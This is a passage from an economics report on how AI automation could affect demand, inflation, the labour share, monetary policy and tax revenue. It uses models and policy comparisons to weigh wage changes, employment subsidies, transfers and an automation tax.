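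Johnson also doubts Citrini's two-year timetable. Before companies can hand a job to AI, they have to redesign how they work, settle who is liable for mistakes and comply with regulations, and earlier technologies such as electricity took years to raise productivity. Public resistance may slow adoption further, and Cameron cites a scenario by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on jobs manageable. Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust, but in Fornaro and Wolf's model with a fixed interest rate, output ends up just as far below its starting point whether automation spreads quickly or slowly.

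New kinds of jobs would change where the economy ends up. Johnson expects jobs in supervising AI systems, checking their output and fitting them into businesses, although he calls the net effect on employment uncertain. If people gained enough new tasks to bring the machines' share in Fornaro and Wolf's example back from 43 to 41 percent, output would fall by about 2.4 percent instead of 7. The number of new jobs and their wages are probably the largest unknowns in this debate.

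### What the central bank can do

The Federal Reserve's policy rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Williams Says Inflation Still Requires More Policy Work* (2026). Williams expects inflation just above 2 percent in 2027, so the real rate is a little under 2 percent. Cutting the policy rate to zero would lower the real rate to about −2 percent. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the economy that fell into a liquidity trap had room for a cut of only half a point.

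The Federal Reserve can therefore respond to a slump if inflation is low enough. But in Fornaro and Wolf's model, the boom that follows begins with rising prices.

### Why automation could raise prices

Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, argued before his appointment that AI would hold inflation down by raising productivity. Rising productivity helped lower prices in the late nineteenth century without stopping growth. If pay holds steady while goods get cheaper, workers can buy more, which would offset some of the spending lost to layoffs.

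That happens when a machine makes workers faster at tasks they keep, as in the chair factory. Automation takes tasks away instead, so employers want less labour at any given wage. Fornaro and Wolf find that this can raise prices at first. In their model, the real wage at full employment is

real wage = labour share × output ÷ workers

The real wage falls if the labour share drops by a larger percentage than output rises. In the first year of the simulation, the labour share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent, a drop of 2.5 percent. Output rises by only 0.4 percent because firms have not yet built the machines they need. The real wage therefore has to fall by about 2.2 percent for everyone to stay employed.

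Employers rarely cut money wages, and in the model wages stay fixed while everyone has a job, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank keeps interest rates low enough for firms to sell everything a fully employed economy can make. Firms want more machines than exist, so the cost of using a machine rises by about 4 percent, and they pass the increase on to customers. A worker earning $20 an hour still earns $20, but a $100 chair now costs about $102.

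This is a price-led response, because prices change while money wages stay the same. A wage-led response would cut pay by 2.2 percent and leave prices unchanged. Fornaro and Wolf assume that pay falls by only 0.1 percent a year for each 1 percent of employment lost, so a cut that large would require heavy unemployment.

The table shows the path that follows from their equations and numbers if the central bank maintains full employment. Output, pay and prices start at 100. The interest rate is the return on owning capital, which is much higher than a central bank's rate.

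| | Labour share | Output | Real wage | Prices | Real interest rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
| First year | 58.5% | 100.4 | 97.8 | 102.2 | 6.7% |
| Third year | 57.4% | 101.5 | 97.0 | 103.1 | 6.6% |
| Eleventh year | 57% | 105.5 | 100.2 | 99.8 | 5.7% |
| Eventually | 57% | 110 | 104.5 | 95.7 | 4.7% |

At the start of the boom, investment rises, but total consumption and real wages fall. Real wages return to their original level only after about ten years, when firms have enough new machines to make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Inflation ends after about three years, and prices then fall slowly.

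If the central bank refuses to accept the early inflation, it has to raise interest rates further and let employment fall. It could then face fast productivity growth, rising prices and a weak job market at the same time.

Warsh's argument and the model differ mainly in how large the productivity gains are and how soon they arrive. In the model, prices would have fallen from the start if output had risen by more than 2.6 percent in the first year. In the long run, they end up about 4 percent lower, as Warsh would expect. Fornaro and Wolf expect early inflation mainly from what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without cutting costs much. The model cannot be used to predict whether AI will be one of them.

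### Inflation from building AI

AI can also raise prices before it replaces any workers, because data centres need chips, electricity and construction workers that other industries want too. Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson has said that AI investment is adding to demand and inflation, while the size and timing of the productivity gains remain uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee has warned that higher prices could spill over into unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*, 2026).

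Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, described signs of this to Brown and Irwin (2026) in *SF Fed president*. Some firms are signing contracts for memory chips in advance, which they rarely do because memory loses value quickly, and others are redesigning products to use fewer chips. She compared the risk to the shortages after the pandemic, when carmakers could not get enough chips to finish their vehicles.

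Daly also said that the giant cloud companies behind the boom are not very sensitive to interest rates, though they may become more sensitive as they borrow more. Higher rates therefore slow AI spending less than they slow spending by other businesses. This could make the economy more dependent on AI investment, which is a risk if that investment later stops.

### The American economy in late 2026

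The official jobs report of 4 December 2026 surprised forecasters. The table combines its figures, as summarised in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), with the latest labour share and the growth figure from Duprey's *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure |
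|---|---|
| Change in jobs, November | −6,000 (forecasters expected about +90,000) |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, or 6.9 million people |
| Share of the adult population in work | 59.3% |
| Average hourly pay | $38.10, up 3.0% in a year |
| Inflation | 3.7% over roughly the same year |
| Labour share, nonfarm business | 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947 |
| Growth in real GDP | About 2.75% a year, up from about 2% in 2025 |

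The labour share is at a record low, yet the economy is growing and most people who want a job have one. Other spending has so far made up for any demand lost as the labour share fell. Pay is rising more slowly than prices, so average hourly pay buys about 0.7 percent less than it did a year ago.

Low unemployment partly reflects people leaving the workforce. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. If all of the million had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would be about 4.5 percent, which is an upper limit because many may have retired. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, the economy has few idle workers left to hire. AI investment helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs, but leisure and hospitality lost 31,000.

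High inflation, falling real pay, heavy investment and rising interest rates resemble the first years of Fornaro and Wolf's simulated boom. But Williams attributes the inflation to tariffs, conflicts in the Middle East and elsewhere, and demand from AI investment, none of which depends on machines replacing workers. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that automation is pushing down real wages.

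For now, the Federal Reserve is worried about too much spending rather than too little. It raised its policy rate in September, and in late November investors saw a 99 percent chance of another increase at its December meeting, according to Sahm. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists still expected another increase after the weak jobs report.

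Williams also described a "two-track economy". Housing and investment outside AI are weak, while AI companies and wealthier households support growth. That growth is less secure than the totals suggest, because both supports depend on people staying confident about AI profits.

### How much job loss could the data be hiding?

Goldman Sachs economists said in their outlook for 2027 that AI had not caused a wave of layoffs. Cameron reports that they expect a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" to last through 2027, with AI displacing more workers after that. Employers named AI as a reason for 121,401 job cuts announced between January and October, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Those 121,401 cuts equal less than 0.1 percent of the labour force, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

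Studies that compare jobs more and less exposed to AI have mostly found no clear difference in employment. Meng and Chen (2026) examined how much job loss these findings leave possible in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Surveys show that American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours, or roughly 36 hours for every 100 hours of use.

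Meng and Chen consider a worst case in which employers turn all of that saved time into job cuts. Employment would then fall by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time spent using AI. They also re-estimated two earlier studies with data from the government's monthly household survey and calculated the largest fall in employment consistent with each.

| Study they re-estimated | Largest fall the data allow | Fall if all saved time became job cuts |
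|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| Chandar | 0.45% | 0.35% |

In both studies the largest possible fall exceeds the worst case, so neither rules out the worst case. A third comparison, of 686 occupations, cannot either, and its margin of error would have to shrink by at least half before it could.

If employers had turned all the reported time savings into job cuts, employment would be about 2 percent lower. That would hurt many people, but the loss would be far smaller than the collapse in Citrini's scenario. This estimate counts only the time that workers report saving, so it would miss jobs that AI does with no worker involved.

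Meng and Chen's result depends on several assumptions, including that AI use rises in proportion to their measure of a job's exposure to AI. They also chose some of their methods after seeing results. Their conclusion is about the limits of the data and is not evidence that the job losses have happened.

Evidence on young workers points more strongly to displacement. Meng and Chen cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 19 percent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tucker found a 12.4 percent decline among those aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. But the 19 percent gap shrinks after allowing for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Young workers in these jobs also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Whatever the cause, slower hiring lowers total pay without layoffs, so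 it doesn't show up in counts of announced job cuts.

### Signs of a demand shortfall

Inflation would help distinguish a demand shortfall from the early, inflationary stage of an automation boom. In the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe, prices rise and full employment requires higher interest rates. In a shortfall, unemployment rises, inflation drops below target, and the central bank cuts rates without getting people back to work. Falling inflation alone would not establish a shortfall, because Williams expects inflation to slow in 2027 as tariffs and energy costs stop pushing up prices, while unemployment stays at 4 percent.

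Total pay would be an early sign, because it captures shorter hours and slow hiring as well as layoffs. If it grew more slowly than prices for several quarters, consumption would have to slow unless households saved less, borrowed more or spent out of wealth. American consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 even though prices rose faster than hourly pay. If share prices fell and consumption then slowed sharply, that would suggest wealth had been supporting consumption while pay was weak.

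Investment figures are more informative after subtracting imported equipment, since only the rest is spending on American output. If that remainder fell while the labour share kept dropping, the economy would be losing its two main sources of spending at once.

None of these measures would show whether AI was the cause. Meng and Chen recommend collecting data on hours of AI use by occupation alongside employment, to see whether jobs disappear where people use AI most. The Goldman Sachs economists note that employment in routine jobs fell sharply in past recessions and did not recover, and they think the full effect of AI on jobs may not become apparent until the next recession.

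## What each policy does when little income comes from wages

Policies that work through wages have less effect as the labour share of national income falls. A 10 percent raise that causes no job losses gives workers another 6 percent of national income if wages are 60 percent of that income, but only 2 percent if wages are 20 percent. Employers that can automate a task can also respond to higher wages by replacing workers with machines.

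The layoff game of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offers a way to compare policies. In their main example a worker costs $100, AI does the same task for $30, and displaced workers get back 30 percent of their pay through new work or benefits. Seven firms automate 65 percent of tasks, although stopping at 35 percent would earn them more as a group. Two formulas give the effect of a change in pay or tax:

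percentage of tasks automated = cost of a worker − cost of AI − tax on the task − sales that the firm itself loses

workers' income = pay × (1 − 0.7 × share of tasks automated)

In the first formula, each dollar counts as one percentage point because fitting AI into the last task costs $100. With no policy, the formula gives 100 − 30 − 0 − 5 = 65. The table applies both formulas to five policies, with income and public money in dollars per original worker. The results are this report's own calculation and do not appear in the paper.

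| Policy | Worker's cost to the firm | Tasks automated | Workers' income | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 65% | $54.50 | – |
| 10% raise | $110 | 74.5% | $52.60 | – |
| 10% pay cut | $90 | 55.5% | $55.00 | – |
| 50% pay cut | $50 | 17.5% | $43.90 | – |
| 10% employment subsidy | $90 | 55% | $61.50 | Costs $4.50 |
| $30 automation tax | $100 | 35% | $75.50 | Raises $10.50 |

### Pay cuts and raises

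After a mandated raise, a firm saves $80 instead of $70 by replacing a worker. Firms then automate almost another tenth of all tasks, and workers as a group end up with less than before. The French industries that moved to a shorter week in 1936 lost output when hourly labor costs jumped, even though they could not replace workers with AI.

A pay cut of 10 percent saves as many jobs as the raise destroys, but those who keep their jobs earn less, so total income hardly changes. According to the formulas, the best wage for workers as a group is about $91, which would raise their income by only about 50 cents. Deeper cuts make them poorer. Firms would stop automating altogether only if pay fell below about $32. Everyone would then have a job, but workers as a group would earn 42 percent less than with no policy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that flexible wages change "when the externality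 bites, not whether it exists".

The comparison is slightly biased against pay cuts, because the formulas let displaced workers' replacement income rise and fall with the wage. If replacement income stayed at $30, workers would have about $56.60 after the 10 percent cut and about $50.60 after the raise.

The model also leaves out much of what earlier sections described. Its firms produce the same amount whatever happens to sales, so no one loses a job because customers disappear, and a raise cannot create jobs by increasing spending. It has no debts or central bank, and it covers only one period, so expectations of further pay cuts do no damage. It measures workers' income in dollars and does not account for AI making goods cheaper. The results therefore describe how pay affects the decision to automate, but are little help in predicting how deep a slump would be.

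### Reflation and the limits of monetary policy

In 1933 reflation helped indebted American farmers because their incomes rose with crop prices. Someone who has lost a job to a machine has no wage to rise with prices, so reflation makes their debts easier to repay only if their benefits or the pay in a new job also go up. Lower interest rates mainly increase spending by firms that invest and by owners whose assets gain value, so they help displaced workers only if that spending creates jobs for them.

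Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits on what a central bank can do about automation. Full employment brings inflation early in the boom, and later the natural rate falls. Their equations imply that the natural rate eventually settles about a third of a percentage point below zero, while the central bank in their model cannot set a real rate lower than zero.

The table compares where the economy ends up with and without that limit.

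| | Central bank can go below zero | Central bank stops at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Up 10% | Up 2% |
| Employment | Full | 6% below full |
| Workers' total income | Up 4.5% | Down 3% |

A third of a point has such a large effect because each drop in spending in the model causes further drops. For each extra dollar of sales, workers spend 57 cents, owners spend 2 cents, and firms add about 32 cents to investment, so a small shortfall grows more than tenfold. The trap would be shallower if investment depended less on current sales. It is also easy to escape, because a lasting expectation of even half a percent inflation would lower the real rate enough.

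Falling wages could make the trap much worse. At the rate Fornaro and Wolf assume, pay and eventually prices would fall by about 0.6 percent a year with employment down 6 percent. This deflation does no harm in their model because the lower bound applies to the real interest rate. In practice, the bound applies to the nominal rate that a central bank announces. If people expected prices to fall by 0.6 percent a year, a nominal rate of zero would become a real rate of 0.6 percent, and output would be almost 9 percent below where it started under the same equations. Employment would drop further, and wages would fall faster. An automation slump could then turn into the deflationary spiral that Keynes feared, driven by pay cuts.

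### Does the natural rate really fall?

American data fit the idea that a lower labour share goes with a lower natural rate. In *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Sophia Cho and John Williams report that the labour share moved between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000 and then fell to about 55 percent. Over the same periods, estimates of the natural rate fell from between 2.5 and 4 percent to about 1 percent.

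Two series that both decline can look related by chance, so Cho and Williams tested whether they keep returning to a stable relationship, and found strong evidence that they do. They then estimated

trend labour share = α × natural rate + constant

with the labour share in logarithms. Each percentage point on the natural rate goes with about 2.5 points on the labour share. When the actual share is away from its trend, half of the gap closes in about three quarters of a year. The estimate barely changes when they allow for a separate downward trend or leave out the years after 2005.

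This only partly supports Fornaro and Wolf. In their model, automation lowers the labour share, which lowers the natural rate, whereas Cho and Williams use the natural rate to predict the labour share. Cho and Williams also warn that other forces, such as longer lives and slower productivity growth, could be moving both. If automation lowered the labour share while productivity growth sped up, the old relationship might not hold.

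Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, sets out why the direction is uncertain. In the standard model the natural rate follows

natural rate = impatience + σ × expected growth of potential output

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The parameter σ measures how much more they must earn on savings to put off spending when they expect to be richer. If σ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, the natural rate rises by one point. Income going to people who save a lot pushes the rate down, and so do workers who save more because they fear for their jobs. Lenzu considers the net effect ambiguous.

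AI's effect on the natural rate depends largely on whether it raises the level of output once or makes output grow faster permanently. A one-time gain raises the natural rate only while output is catching up, as in the boom Fornaro and Wolf describe. Information technology added about one percentage point a year to American productivity growth for roughly a decade before the gain faded, and nobody could tell at the time whether it would last. A central bank that fails to notice a fall in the natural rate will keep its own rate too high. By Cho and Williams' estimate, a fall in the labour share should prompt it to check whether the natural rate has fallen.

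### Employment subsidies

A subsidy lowers what a worker costs the firm without lowering what the worker earns. In the layoff game, a 10 percent subsidy and a 10 percent pay cut both reduce the firm's cost of a worker to $90, and firms automate about the same number of tasks. With the subsidy, the worker still receives $100, so workers' income is $61.50 instead of $55. A raise fails because it increases the firm's cost along with the worker's pay.

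The model leaves out who pays for the subsidy. The subsidy would cost $4.50 per original worker, mostly for jobs that firms would have kept anyway, while workers' income would rise by $7. If the government taxed workers to fund it, they would keep $2.50 of the gain. If it taxed owners, who spend nothing in this market, workers would keep all of the gain and the tax would not reduce sales.

Fornaro and Wolf recommend such subsidies because they help with both limits on monetary policy. By their equations, a subsidy of 2.2 percent of pay in the first year of the simulated boom would make labour cheap enough to keep everyone employed without inflation and without changing money wages or real wages.

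The price effect of the subsidy follows from their formula for the price level. With money wages fixed,

price level ∝ (1 − subsidy) × wage ÷ labour share ÷ output per worker

so prices fall in proportion to the subsidy. In the liquidity trap it helps in a different way, by moving income to people who spend it. A subsidy of only about 1 percent of pay would restore full employment in their simulation, because every extra dollar of spending leads to so much more.

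A subsidy can also reduce investment. At full employment, extra spending by workers cannot raise output. In the first year, the subsidy would raise workers' consumption by about 1.3 percent of output. The central bank would have to raise interest rates to hold back other spending, and firms would build fewer of the machines that raise wages later. In a trap the effect reverses, because factories are idle and better sales give firms a reason to invest. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to take investment into account when setting the subsidy, which suggests keeping it small in a boom and raising it in a slump.

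A subsidy slows automation in the layoff game but not in Fornaro and Wolf's model. In the layoff game, each further task is harder to automate, so a 10 percent subsidy keeps workers doing a tenth of all tasks. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a machine does every newly automated task for about 23 percent less than a worker. A subsidy smaller than that does not change firms' decisions to automate those tasks, and they assume the government keeps it small enough.

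They also assume that the government pays for it with a fixed tax on capital owners that does not depend on how much they invest or earn. Real governments rarely levy such a tax. The closest practical version is a cut in labour taxes, but those taxes bring in most of the money that governments would have to replace.

### Payments that do not come from an employer

A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. In the layoff game it raises workers' incomes and firms' sales, but firms still automate 65 percent of tasks because they get the extra sales no matter how many people they lay off. If higher profits attract new firms, automation rises slightly because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. With fourteen firms instead of seven, it would be 67.5 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that this result may not apply to other kinds of basic income.

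Payments only to displaced workers address the loss of sales more directly. If benefits replace 60 percent of a displaced worker's lost pay instead of 30, firms automate slightly more, 67 percent, because layoffs reduce their sales by less. But the level of automation that is best for firms jointly rises from 35 to 50 percent, so the gap between the two levels shrinks from 30 points to 17. Workers' income rises to $73.10 per original worker, at a cost of $20.10.

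Paying the same $20.10 to every worker would raise their income slightly more, to $74.60. But each displaced worker would receive about $50 in all instead of $60, and people who still had jobs would get the rest. Targeted payments do more for those who lost most, but they can weaken the incentive to look for work or retrain. Training programmes avoid that problem if they lead to jobs, but they take longer.

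Sharing profits with workers does more to raise their income than to slow automation. If every firm gave its workers all of its profits, automation in the example would fall only from 65 to 61 percent, because workers spend half of what they receive in this market and most of that goes to their employer's rivals. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it shared would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

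A pure profit tax leaves automation unchanged. If the government takes a quarter of profits, the choice that earned a firm the most before tax still earns it the most after tax. The revenue can pay for any of the transfers above. But many real capital taxes are not pure profit taxes. If a firm cannot deduct the full cost of its equipment, the tax makes machines more expensive and slows both automation and investment that creates jobs.

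The main objection to a basic income is its cost. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimated that the government would gain only about $1 trillion a year from AI by 2036, even on optimistic assumptions. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $3,000 a year would use up all of it. A basic income funded by taxes on wages mostly moves money between workers and adds less to spending than one funded by taxes on owners. A payment of $3,000 a year would not replace anyone's salary, and justifying a much larger one would require evidence that jobs have disappeared for good.

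### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the automating firm takes from its rivals:

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) = $35 × 6 ÷ 7 = $30

Here ℓ is the total loss of sales from automating one task, and N is the number of firms. The firm already bears $5 of the loss, and the tax makes it bear the other $30, so it stops at 35 percent. This type of tax is called Pigouvian after A. C. Pigou, who also defended falling wages. Of the policies examined, only this tax closes the whole gap.

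A $10 tax on each automated task would affect firms' decisions to automate exactly as much as a $10 subsidy on each human task. In both cases firms automate 55 percent of tasks and workers' income is $61.50. The subsidy costs $4.50 per original worker, and the tax raises $5.50. The subsidy lowers firms' costs and the tax raises them, so early in an automation boom the tax would probably add to inflation, while the subsidy would reduce it.

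If the government returns the tax revenue to firms in equal amounts, they earn the same profits as under a perfect agreement, but displaced workers get none of it. If it instead pays each displaced worker the tax on the task they lost, firms lose fewer sales and a lower tax is enough. In the example, the tax settles at $21, firms automate 45.5 percent of tasks, and workers' income rises to $77.70. A law requiring employers to pay $21 in severance for each automated task would have the same effect.

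All these figures take firms' profits as the only goal. A government that also cares about workers' income would want a higher tax, and the model's optimum is very sensitive to the weight given to that income. Giving it half the weight of profits is enough to make the best level of automation zero. This result suggests that the model leaves out a lot, since it doesn't count the benefit people get from cheaper goods.

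The strongest objection concerns how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they recover only 30 percent, the $30 tax raises total profits by $4.50 per original worker, once firms get the revenue back. If they quickly found equally good jobs, automation would destroy no spending, and the same tax would lower profits by $4.50 per original worker by stopping useful automation. The tax breaks even at a recovery of 65 percent. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses in the past, which favours the tax, but nobody yet knows how workers displaced by AI will fare.

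Other objections are practical. A tax authority would have to decide what counts as an automated task, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that payroll and purchasing records could be enough for a rough estimate. Firms could also move the automated work abroad, so countries might have to act together or tax imports, as some propose for carbon.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that some tax reforms already make sense, while others would undermine efficiency until AI systems are far more autonomous. OpenAI has also called for taxes on automated labour, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, but mainly to replace lost payroll tax, and it says these taxes need not slow AI adoption. A tax that does not slow adoption can raise revenue, but it cannot correct the over-automation in the layoff game.

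### Paying for policy when taxes rest on wages

Governments need money to fund subsidies and transfers, and most depend on taxing work. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, written for the research organisation RAND, calculated that individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, also from RAND, estimates that taxes on labour alone make up two-thirds of federal revenue, and Brookings puts the share at about three-quarters. The first figure is higher partly because it includes income tax on dividends and other investment income.

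To see how this weakens the budget, suppose income is 100 and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent.

| Labour share | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Total revenue | Capital tax rate that keeps revenue at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 15% |
| 57% | 17.1 | 6.5 | 23.6 | 16% |
| 30% | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 21% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 24% |

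Price and Suresh find that the American corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labour. They simulate AI that displaces 10 percent of workers or all workers, and vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or only what the service costs to run. Even if the 10 percent find similar jobs, the temporary loss of tax revenue is as large as in a recession. The loss is especially large if AI takes highly paid office jobs, since people in those jobs pay much of the income tax.

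Where AI suppliers have monopolies, the lost wages become profits, which the government can tax. If AI is cheap and widely available, competition passes the savings on to customers and leaves little profit. Prices fall, and so may nominal GDP, even if the economy produces as much as before. Tax receipts then shrink while the government's debt stays the same. This is the problem Fisher described, with the government as the debtor. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal tools to stop such a spiral, but cautiously, because borrowing to do so adds to the debt.

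Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers will probably find other work. The example supports part of this argument. When the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, revenue drops by less than 2 percent, and 2 percent more output would make up the loss. In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, where output eventually rises by 10 percent, the government would collect more revenue than before.

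Growth may not bring in much tax revenue, though. The Yale Budget Lab modelled rapid AI growth with a falling labour share and found that it would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of the projected $2.2 trillion deficit, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines combinations of faster productivity growth, job loss and a higher capital share. World Commerce Review's column on this work, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, notes that federal debt still rises considerably relative to GDP even where benefit payments grow more slowly than the economy. The money for large transfers would therefore have to come mainly from new taxes.

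### When the labour share nears zero

Policies that work through pay lose their effect as the labour share approaches zero. In the invented economy from earlier sections, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar of income, owners spend 40 cents, and investment and other spending stay at 30. The table shows what it would take to keep output at 100 by bringing workers' income back to 60.

| Labour share | Output with no policy | Extra income workers need | Share of capital income that would supply it | Employment subsidy that would supply it |
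|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 86 | 10 | 20% | 17% of pay |
| 30% | 67 | 30 | 43% | 50% of pay |
| 5% | 52 | 55 | 58% | 92% of pay |
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 60% | None |

At a labour share of 50 percent, a wage subsidy could plausibly be enough. At 5 percent, the government would be paying 92 percent of every wage, which is effectively a transfer, and the subsidy would reach only people who still had jobs. Below some labour share, household spending has to come from transfers or from owning capital. The figures would be smaller if investment grew strongly or capital owners bought more. Imas doubts that automation will ever go this far.

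The automation tax would also stop preventing layoffs. Suppose that in the layoff game AI cost nothing to run and fitting it into the last task cost $50 instead of $100. Automating every task would then be best even for the firms as a group, and the $30 tax would not save any jobs. It would still raise $30 for each original worker, which could pay for transfers. Workers' income would be $30 without the tax and $60 with it.

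Transfers and ownership both move capital income to people who spend more of it, but they fail in different ways. Transfers depend on the government continuing to tax owners, who would have most of the income and perhaps most of the political influence. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) favours heavier taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations as one way to share the gains. In the bottom rows of the table, around three-fifths of capital income would have to go to transfers, on top of the taxes that pay for everything else. Taxes that heavy could reduce the investment that keeps output up, especially if one country imposed them alone.

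Households that own capital receive income from it without a yearly vote, but they have to acquire the capital before their wages disappear. At a 5 percent return, a household needs $600,000 of shares to earn $30,000 a year. Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* (2026) points to "Trump accounts", investment accounts for millions of American children, as a way to spread ownership. Children who receive an account now will have decades for it to grow, but workers who lose their jobs in the next few years will have little time to save. Dividends also fall in a slump, when households need them most.

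Broad ownership supports spending only if the new owners save less of their income than the rich do. Fornaro and Wolf assume that people save more of their income as they become wealthier. On that assumption, shares spread across many small owners would sustain more spending than the same shares held by a few people.

Both approaches also depend on capital earning income. If competition drove the price of AI down to its running cost, as in one of Price and Suresh's scenarios, there would be little profit to tax or to pay out as dividends. Each dollar of transfers would buy more, but the government would have to raise it by taxing sales or other kinds of property, such as land. While prices were falling, the government could also pay households with newly created money, which would support prices as well as spending. It would have to stop once inflation returned to target, and by then it would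 need a lasting source of revenue.
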